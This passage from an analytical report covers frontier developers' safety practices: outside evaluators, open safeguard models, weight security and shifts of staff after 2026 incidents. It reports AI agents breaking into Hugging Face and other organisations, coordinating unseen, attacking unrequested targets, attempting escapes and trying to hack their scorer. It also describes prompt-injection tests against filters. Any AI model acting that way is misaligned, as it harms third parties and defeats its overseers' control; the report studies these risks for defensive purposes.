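| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects give outsiders access to some important evidence, but they fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

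Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, though, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

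More basically, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An evaluator might show that a monitor catches most misbehaviour without learning whether managers act on its warnings. By December, then, METR's access at Anthropic was much closer to an employee's than any access OpenAI had announced.

### Why developers rely on outsiders

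A shortage of staff explains little of developers' use of external evaluators. If developers used outsiders mainly to make up for small teams, xAI would rely on them heavily, but it has little visible testing, internal or external. OpenAI and Anthropic test extensively in-house and also have the most ambitious arrangements with outsiders. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it worked with a range of external testers. A lack of particular skills better explains some of the external work, especially in biology, where few people have the necessary expertise.

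Threat models help explain what the newer arrangements examine. A company can learn a lot about misuse by customers from tests just before release, but if it also worries about its own agents, it needs to check training, internal use and its monitors too. Anthropic had begun such checks before the 2026 break-ins made them a public issue. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with access to the unredacted text, an internal critique and interviews with key employees. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood began on the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the planning almost certainly started earlier.

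Pressure from governments and the public better explains why both companies made larger promises in the autumn. OpenAI linked its November programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro reported the programme in the same week that California sued the company over its agents' conduct. In June, OpenAI had already begun a release with a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

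The companies also have commercial reasons to invite outside evaluators. Reuters notes that they present these evaluations as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, and hosting six evaluators costs much less than delaying a model. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to study its progress. But a wish for good publicity doesn't easily explain the invitation, because Anthropic let METR reach its own conclusions, and METR's report drew attention to how fast the company was moving while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

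In late November Amodei went further and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. If that became law, every developer would have outside evaluators whatever its concerns, so having them would no longer be much evidence of a developer's own priorities. Better evidence would be how much each company let them see beyond the legal minimum.

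## Open safeguard models and safety tools

Anyone can download some of the software that developers have built for their own safety work. Some of these releases are safeguard models, which label or block harmful inputs and outputs of another model. A small company can use one to screen users' conversations with its chatbot. Other releases are research tools. Anthropic's Petri tests how a model behaves in simulated conversations, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope helps researchers see which concepts a model is using.

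The developers that release safeguard models also let people download at least some of their chat models. Anthropic doesn't offer its chat models for download, and it has released research tools but no safeguard model. The safety models and tools a company releases therefore seem to depend at least as much on how it distributes its models as on the risks it worries about.

### Fixed lists and written policies

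Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to recognise 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to false information about voting. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model reads a user's message or a chatbot's answer and writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a code for the kind of harm. With the previous version, developers can instead use a score and choose a cut-off. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* defines the score as the probability that the first word of the verdict is "unsafe".

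OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with each piece of content and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. A company that changes a rule has to retrain a traditional classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard it only has to edit the policy.

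Mistral's Shieldstral also follows the operator's own rules, but it doesn't write out any reasoning. The operator asks a yes-or-no question about the content, such as whether it promotes physical violence. The model assigns a number to each answer, and *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the formula that turns the two numbers into a score:

score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the number for "yes" is 2 and the number for "no" is 0, the score is about 88%, which is above the standard cut-off of 50%, so the content counts as a violation. To stop the model from answering "yes" to anything unpleasant, Mistral's researchers paired the same text with different questions in training. For a threat to burn down a house, the right answer might be "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about kidnapping.

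### One message, two policies

In 1996, a profanity filter prevented residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening AOL accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces its advice on choosing a safeguard model with this example. Modern models seldom make such crude mistakes, but a verdict that is reasonable for one service can still be wrong for another.

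Two companies could give the same safeguard model different policies for judging a chatbot reply such as "Ibuprofen can upset your stomach, so take it with food."

| | Pharmacy's help service | Homework app for children |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Allow general advice found on a medicine's packet. Flag advice to exceed the stated dose. | Flag any advice on taking medicine. Allow answers that tell the child to ask an adult. |
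| Label | Allowed | Violation |
| Reason | The message repeats standard advice. | The message tells a child how to take a medicine. |

Both labels are correct. Llama Guard 4 might flag the message for both companies, because one of its 14 categories covers specialised medical, legal and financial advice. The pharmacy could ignore that category, but it would then miss answers that describe dangerous activities as safe, which the category also covers.

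A written policy protects only against the risks its author remembered to include. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another model of this type, acknowledges that the model may label a risk as safe if the policy doesn't cover it. The policy in the table, used alone, would not protect the pharmacy against a chatbot that insulted its customers. A fixed list has the advantage of already covering risks such as hate speech and self-harm.

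OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy include definitions, criteria and borderline examples, and advises against words such as "generally". One of its sample policies allows a teenager to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but not where to buy it for an online challenge that involves taking too much. The best length seems to be 400 to 600 tokens, roughly a page, because a much longer policy can confuse a model.

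### What developers have released

The table lists the main releases. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B). A dash marks a detail missing from the developers' pages cited here, and "none found" means there is no clear sign of an update since the release.

| Release | Developer | Date | Size | Licence | Latest sign of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12B | Llama 4 Community License | Still Meta's latest in March 2026 |
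| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | 20B and 120B | Apache 2.0 | New policies for it in March 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | October 2025 | 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Apache 2.0 | None found |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | 9B, among others | – | ShieldGemma 2, for images, in March 2025 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | August 2026 | 3B | Apache 2.0 | New release |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | For Gemma 3 models up to 27B | – | Follows a 2024 version |
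| Petri | Anthropic | October 2025 | – | Open source | Version 3.0 in May 2026 |
| Bloom | Anthropic | – | – | Open source | Integrated with Petri in May 2026 |

The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Meta's stricter licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask for permission. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still called Llama Guard 4 the company's latest safeguard model almost a year after its release. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reports that Meta has also released LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several safeguard models, and Prompt Guard 2, which detects attempts to trick a model.

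The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version checks an answer token by token as the chatbot writes it, so a company can stop a harmful answer partway through. Nvidia has its own guard models and also hosts Meta's. Nvidia's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) lists a release date of 29 April 2025 for the Meta model.

Anthropic's research tools have changed most since their release. *Petri* (2025) reports a first trial that used 111 starting instructions on 14 frontier models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and ways to make the tests more realistic. Because models often recognise when they are being tested, Anthropic added an option in version 3.0 to test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in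 real use. Petri looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, while Bloom examines a chosen behaviour in more depth.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes sparse autoencoders, tools that separate overlapping concepts, for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, up to 27B. A university can therefore study how these models work without paying to train the tools itself. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the company's interpretability team says it has made basic research on such tools a lower priority, so a release can reflect a team's past work better than its plans.

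### How accurate the models are

Developers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items the model catches) with precision (the share of its flags that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score combines recall, the share of harmful content a model catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In Meta's own tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, for an F1 score of 61%. *Shieldstral* reports an average F1 score of 84.9% on text. The two scores come from different tests, so they do not show that Mistral's model is better. Meta declined to publish comparisons with rival models because those models follow different definitions of harm.

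OpenAI used an even stricter measure, which gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% for the larger model. A score this low is consistent with fairly high accuracy on each policy, since a model that applied each of five independent policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, so OpenAI did keep a somewhat better tool for itself.

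OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which also needs more time and computing power. Classifying from a written policy is most useful when a threat is new or examples are scarce.

Safeguard models also have to read text written by people who want to fool them. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary model it was built from. The smaller one passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. OpenAI considers this less important because the public shouldn't be talking to a safeguard model directly. But the content it judges arrives as a user message, so a spammer could hide instructions in the spam.

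gpt-oss-safeguard's explanations are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. Reading the reasoning may help a moderator find mistakes faster, but she still needs to check that reasoning against the policy.

### Languages other than English

In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught only 43% of harmful answers in seven languages other than English. It wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers in those languages, compared with 11% in English. A company that tested it only in English would probably overestimate how well it protected users who speak other languages.

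*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several models on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages. The researchers were promoting their own guardrail system, so they had a stake in the comparison, but none of the models below is theirs. The figures are F1 scores.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
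| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 55.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 43.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 41.7 |

These results support Alibaba's claim that Qwen3Guard works well in many languages. WildGuard, another open model, had the best result in English and by far the worst in Arabic, so an English score can be a poor guide to performance in other languages.

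Llama Guard 4 did better in Arabic than in English, so language can't be the main reason for its low scores. More likely, Meta's 14 categories don't match this test's definition of toxic. A rude message may be toxic without encouraging a crime or demeaning anyone's religion. Meta was right that such comparisons are partly unfair, but a deployer (a company that builds a product on somebody else's model) still needs to know that Llama Guard 4 may miss ordinary abuse.

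OpenAI has published little on how well gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content in languages other than English. It did test the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version averaged about 81% but scored 60% in Yoruba. The model may well apply policies less accurately in Yoruba too, but the test didn't measure how much less.

### Who uses the releases

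By June 2026, Llama Guard 4 had about 155,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads are weak evidence of adoption, because one company's servers may download the same file many times, and some people try a model and then delete it. Mozilla.ai's library of guardrails for developers supports Llama Guard 3 and *gpt-oss-safeguard*. According to its *Llama Guard* page, the library deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, which has a different design for handling images.

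The chat service Discord helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, along with ROOST, a non-profit that develops free safety tools for online services. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. In October 2026, ROOST added a small model from the company Musubi that can apply a written policy quickly enough for live chat. This suggests developers are still building on the idea, but it doesn't show how many services rely on OpenAI's model every day.

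The evidence of adoption is better for Petri. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* says that the company has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, also built its own auditing tool, Gram, on Petri, which is much stronger evidence of Petri's usefulness than a download count.

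### What a company sells and what it gives away

Meta could not filter conversations on downloaded copies of Llama, so it offered safeguard models alongside it and relied on people to use them. Alibaba and Mistral also let people download their models. Nvidia sells chips for running AI models, so it benefits when more companies can safely run models of any kind.

According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. OpenAI and Google also offer smaller models for download, and both have released safeguard models built from them. Anthropic has no downloadable models to protect. Its classifiers protect Claude, and releasing them could help attackers practise bypassing them. A count of released safeguard models would therefore show none for Anthropic, despite its extensive work on classifiers.

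The same reasoning helps explain Gemma Scope. Outsiders need a model's weights to examine its internals, so Google's release of Gemma made this kind of tool possible. Petri needs only conversations with a model, so it also works on closed models such as Anthropic's. Anthropic probably built a tool for finding deception rather than, say, bad medical advice because it is concerned about misalignment. How it distributes its models doesn't explain that choice.

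These releases only partly support the common claim about the companies' priorities. Most of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories concern crimes and everyday content, only one covers weapons of mass destruction, and none covers a model that deceives its developer. Petri and Gemma Scope mainly serve alignment research. But OpenAI has also released content filters, and Google has released both content filters and tools for alignment research. Mistral released Shieldstral two months after the Future of Life Institute had found no safety framework from the company, so a company that has published little about safety may still be working on it.

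The releases are even weaker evidence of how much a company spends on each kind of work. OpenAI built Safety Reasoner for its own products, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute. Adapting Safety Reasoner's method for gpt-oss-safeguard probably cost much less than developing the method. The 16% figure is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the release, though it covers only some launches.

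Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, its first since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). If distribution is the main reason for releasing safeguard models, Meta should soon replace or update Llama Guard 4. If it does neither while people are downloading the new model, that explanation will look weaker.

### Help, or a transfer of responsibility

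The best argument for these releases is that they save small companies work they would otherwise do badly or not at all. Few start-ups can afford to label tens of thousands of examples. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI published policies on subjects such as harmful body ideals and romantic role-play. Robbie Torney of the non-profit Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, says many developers had been starting from scratch.

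Outsiders can also use a model that takes written policies as input to address harms its developer has neglected. After working with OpenAI, the organisation everyone.ai wrote a policy on excessive reliance on chatbots, a subject that companies seldom study in public. OpenAI did not have to approve the policy or train a new model for it.

Public releases also make outside checks possible. The OpenGuardrails researchers found WildGuard's weakness in Arabic because they could run the model themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new classifier for images of abuse, and the company published the classifier's test results. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue that the results are themselves a contribution, because platforms had relied on a handful of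 classifiers whose makers disclosed very little about how well they worked.

The main objection to open safeguard models is that an AI company can release a free filter and then blame others for any harm. Meta's licence makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether its software is suitable. OpenAI says developers who adopt gpt-oss-safeguard decide "how, if at all" to use its classifications and are best placed to understand the risks of their own products.

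OpenAI has a point, because a deployer knows its users and can choose suitable rules, as the pharmacy and the homework app show. But the deployer didn't train the chatbot and may have nobody who can measure how often the filter fails in Thai. The division of responsibility seems fair when the developer supplies sensible default rules and honest test results for the languages its customers use. It is much less fair when the developer uses an optional filter to justify releasing a model that is unsafe without one.

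A separate filter is even easier to avoid than an open model's refusals, because anyone can leave it out. Such filters can protect an honest company from some of its users, but they can't protect the public from a criminal who runs his own chatbot. An attacker can also download the filter a service uses and try different wordings until one gets through, without alerting anyone.

Research tools such as Petri raise fewer of these problems, because their findings can be useful to people who never install them. But a developer that controls a popular test could make it easier for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. A company interested only in publicity would have had less reason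 to give up control of the tool's development.

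## Security of model weights and internal systems

Security staff try to prevent theft of model weights, leaks of research secrets, and sabotage. A developer can't undo the theft of its best model's weights the way it can replace a faulty filter. Companies have reason to pay for security whether they fear catastrophe or their competitors, which is less true of other kinds of safety work.

### What a thief gets

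Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which may be possible to work out from the weights. Running the model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

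Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large. Large models take up terabytes, and a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed it takes more than 18 days, so the company has a much better chance of noticing the theft. In August 2026 Anthropic began blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and cut the number of accounts that could reach the weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

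Research secrets are much harder to contain. An engineer can memorize a new training method, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these secrets.

### Thieves, insiders, states and AI agents

An outside thief can usually rely on ordinary methods, such as guessing a password, tricking an employee or using a known flaw that the company has not yet fixed. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to get at model weights, and the researchers found real cases of most of them. One method requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device.

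Insiders already have some of the access that a thief wants. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that people might take jobs at the company under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a serious one. A developer that rents its computers also has to trust the people who run the data centre.

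Hostile states can combine these methods with ones that few criminals can afford, such as reading secrets from the signals that equipment gives off. They can also wait years for a chance. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of reports that a state has stolen a particular model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

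The developer's own AI agents are a newer problem. An agent that writes code for a company already has access to its network, so defences against outsiders don't stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the summer's break-ins by the company's models on a failure of operational security as well as two alignment faults, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Part of the company's response was ordinary security work. Staff moved risky tests to better-isolated systems, added automatic blocks on escape attempts, and had unreleased models try to break out to find weaknesses for staff to repair. Such barriers keep an agent away from other companies' computers and can also stop it from sending out its own weights.

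### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker a company at that level should be able to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 must also be able to stop the attackers for levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who tries leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A gang that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies |
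| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An employee who copies files before resigning |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | An agency for which the developer is one target among many |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An agency that builds new tools to attack this one developer |

To set the levels, RAND's researchers asked experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each attack method against an average technology company. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it stops becomes feasible. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the first three kinds of attacker but feasible for states.

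A security level describes an aim and does not guarantee success. The experts' scores also apply to a single operation, and a determined attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%.

The upper levels are also less certain than the lower ones, because the experts agreed much less about what states can do. Developers may have far to go, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still stored on researchers' laptops. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for data centres, claims only that a system meeting them "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

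Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report. That report lists incorrect configuration among its 38 routes to a model's weights. Even so, Irregular was the outside tester in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro, and Anthropic traced its own to a misconfigured test environment.

### What the four developers promise

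The developers describe security in different terms, so their commitments are hard to compare. A dash marks a detail that the company statements cited here omit.

| Developer | What calls for stronger security | Level of security named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help for novices with chemical or biological weapons; automation of top research teams | Protection against "most attackers" today, with research on stopping the best-resourced ones |
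| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons, cyberattack or manipulation; acceleration or automation of AI research | RAND level 2+ for the first three, 3 for acceleration and 4 for full automation |
| OpenAI | High ability in areas such as biology and AI self-improvement | Stronger controls |
| Meta | – | – |

Google DeepMind is the most specific about security levels, but it only recommends them. The highest level it recommends is below the one meant to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Anthropic's moonshot research is aimed at that kind of attacker. In May 2026, that research centred on provable inference and a mock secure research environment. But Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

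If 95 of every 100 attackers are amateurs and ordinary criminals, a company could keep a promise to stop "most attackers" and still lose its weights to the first capable spy agency that tries to steal them.

Meta is the hardest to classify because it runs its most capable models on its own computers but has released the weights of others.

Published outside reviews mostly cover topics other than the security of weights and internal systems. OpenAI's four embedded projects examine how its models behave and how well it tests and monitors them, not whether a foreign state could steal the weights. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but the review Anthropic announced in August was about break-ins by its models.

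### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur reports three main security measures in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. The new clusters are not necessarily fully isolated, and any model that serves customers needs some connection to those customers.

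Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. A company that searches harder will find more of them, so a rival with a lower count might be less secure. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

Anthropic is replacing software from other suppliers with its own, partly written by Claude. This reduces the risk that an attacker will reach Anthropic by corrupting a program that many companies use. But new software has new faults, and fewer outsiders will look for them. Using Claude to write software also makes the company rely more on Claude, which is one of the possible intruders.

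The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. It also points out that the delay was already known, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed it. The prospectus makes the delay more credible, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't show that the new defences work.

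### Why security is hard to compare

Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, though a company with poor security can give the same good reasons for silence as one with strong security.

Much of the cost also goes to ordinary corporate security. The system that checks employees' identities protects payroll and customer data as well as model weights, so the company would need it even if its models were harmless. Google and Meta share such systems across businesses far larger than their AI laboratories.

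Security's share of safety staff can depend heavily on which engineers are counted. A technology company might have 200 alignment researchers and 1,000 security engineers, 50 of whom work only on protecting AI models. Counting all the engineers puts security at 83% of the two groups combined, while counting only the 50 puts it at 20%. Both figures are correct, but a small developer that works only on AI would have less reason to count just some of its security engineers, so comparing the two companies could be very misleading.

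### Two motives for the same lock

Companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models, and the danger to the public adds another. The two are easy to confuse:

value of a security upgrade = fall in the chance of theft × (loss to the company + harm to others)

Suppose an upgrade costs $300 million and cuts the chance of theft from 15% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the upgrade saves it an average of $200 million, so a purely commercial company would not buy it. A company that also counted $4 billion of harm to others would value the upgrade at $600 million and buy it. But if a theft would cost the company $5 billion, both companies would buy the upgrade, and we could not infer their motives from their spending.

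The leading developers are probably closer to the last case. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion after its listing. A company with that much to lose can justify a great deal of security out of self-interest alone.

Defences against distillation show the same overlap. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic warns that copied models lack proportionate safeguards and that copying lets rivals match its abilities for a fraction of the cost. Either concern would justify the work. The company estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%.

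The six-week delay is somewhat better evidence of a safety motive, because Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But he puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, and a theft could wipe out much of it, so a purely commercial company might also find a six-week delay worthwhile. The delay was also meant to improve alignment, so we can't attribute all of it to security.

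A security measure that costs more than the weights are worth might still pay for itself if it attracts good researchers. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

The thresholds that trigger tighter security help a little in distinguishing safety motives from commercial ones. Anthropic tightened its security in 2025 because of a model's results on tests of weapons-related abilities, which bring in little revenue. However, that model was also its newest and among its most valuable. The motive for Google DeepMind's highest security level is also hard to identify, since a model that could fully automate AI research would be both extremely dangerous and extremely profitable.

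How a developer protects its retired models would be a better test of whether it fears catastrophic misuse or cares only about sales. A model loses commercial value once customers move to its successor, but it can still help someone make a weapon until other available models are just as capable. A company that cared only about sales would let the protection lapse. Developers could provide this evidence without revealing their defences by letting an outside auditor confirm that they guard dangerous old models as closely as new ones.

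## How portfolios changed when the evidence of risk changed

The size of a company's safety budget rarely shows whether it fears a catastrophe or a commercial loss, but a change in the budget might. If developers divide their safety work according to threat models, they should move people and computing power towards a threat when they get new evidence about it. Developers got such evidence in the summer of 2026, and within five months OpenAI and Anthropic both reported moving effort to safety. The reasons for these moves are hard to determine, though, because governments, employees and investors were reacting to the same events.

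### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its systems had caused it, according to KTVU. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that the agents had coordinated through message boards without anyone noticing. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) adds that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that scored them.

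This evidence made it more plausible that models would act against their developer's wishes and that the developer would not notice. It was irrelevant to whether a chatbot can worsen a teenager's loneliness or help a novice grow a virus. If the threat-model view is right, alignment, security and the monitoring of internal systems should therefore have gained people after July, and biological safeguards and consumer safety should have gained few.

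Developers also had evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to Ball, Amodei gave this acceleration and the Hugging Face break-in as his two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. He had thought a 2023 call for a pause was premature, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

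If today's models misbehave in realistic ways, alignment researchers can learn more from each experiment, which makes their work more productive as well as more urgent. A company might reasonably have moved people into alignment in 2026 because of the higher productivity alone, so such a move isn't proof that its estimate of the danger had changed.

### What moved

The table lists the main shifts of effort reported in 2026, including one from before the break-in.

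| When | Company | What moved | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By February | OpenAI | Computing power and staff (OpenAI disputes this) | Experimental research | Language models for ChatGPT |
| August | OpenAI | Computing power for wider monitoring | Not stated | Monitoring of its own models |
| August | Anthropic | About 150 engineers, reportedly | Product work | Security, reliability and privacy |
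| September | OpenAI | 5% to 10% of computing power, reportedly | Training | Safety |
| Autumn | Anthropic | Dozens of technical staff | Mainly reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| From late November | Anthropic | More than 100 others | Not stated | The same four areas |

The February case shows how a company can move resources without new evidence of danger. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's latest Gemini model beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too little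 to test an idea. Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing and investment. The dispute was about research in general, but it is relevant to safety work because safety researchers also need computing power.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it used the time to harden its research environments and widen its monitoring, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The extra monitoring changes OpenAI's mix of safety work because the company has to keep paying for it, while the pause by itself does not, since the chips may just sit idle until it ends.

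Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September that 5% to 10% of OpenAI's computing power had shifted from training to safety. Monitoring could account for most of that shift. OpenAI's monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so if those models used between a quarter and half of the company's total, monitoring them would take 5% to 10%. In that case, very little of the shifted computing power went to new alignment research.

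According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI gave a further account on 18 November, describing temporary halts in training some systems, the delay of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs models run inside the company and lets staff stop them quickly.

Anthropic acted later. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause, although it had disclosed three weeks earlier that its own models had broken into three organisations. In August it reportedly reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, partly to work on reliability and privacy, which matter to any business customer. This move fits the usefulness explanation at least as well as fear of misaligned models.

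The autumn moves are more informative because the people came from teams that make models more capable. Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff moved, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and inference (running finished models). The second group, of more than 100, included some senior technical team leaders, though the company could have moved junior staff instead if it only wanted a larger number to announce.

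Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. During those days, the model can work on security, alignment and safety once staff have cleared it for internal use. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was already leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, so two weeks of a new model's labour could contribute substantially to this work, and a count of employees would not include that contribution.

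### Moves without a baseline

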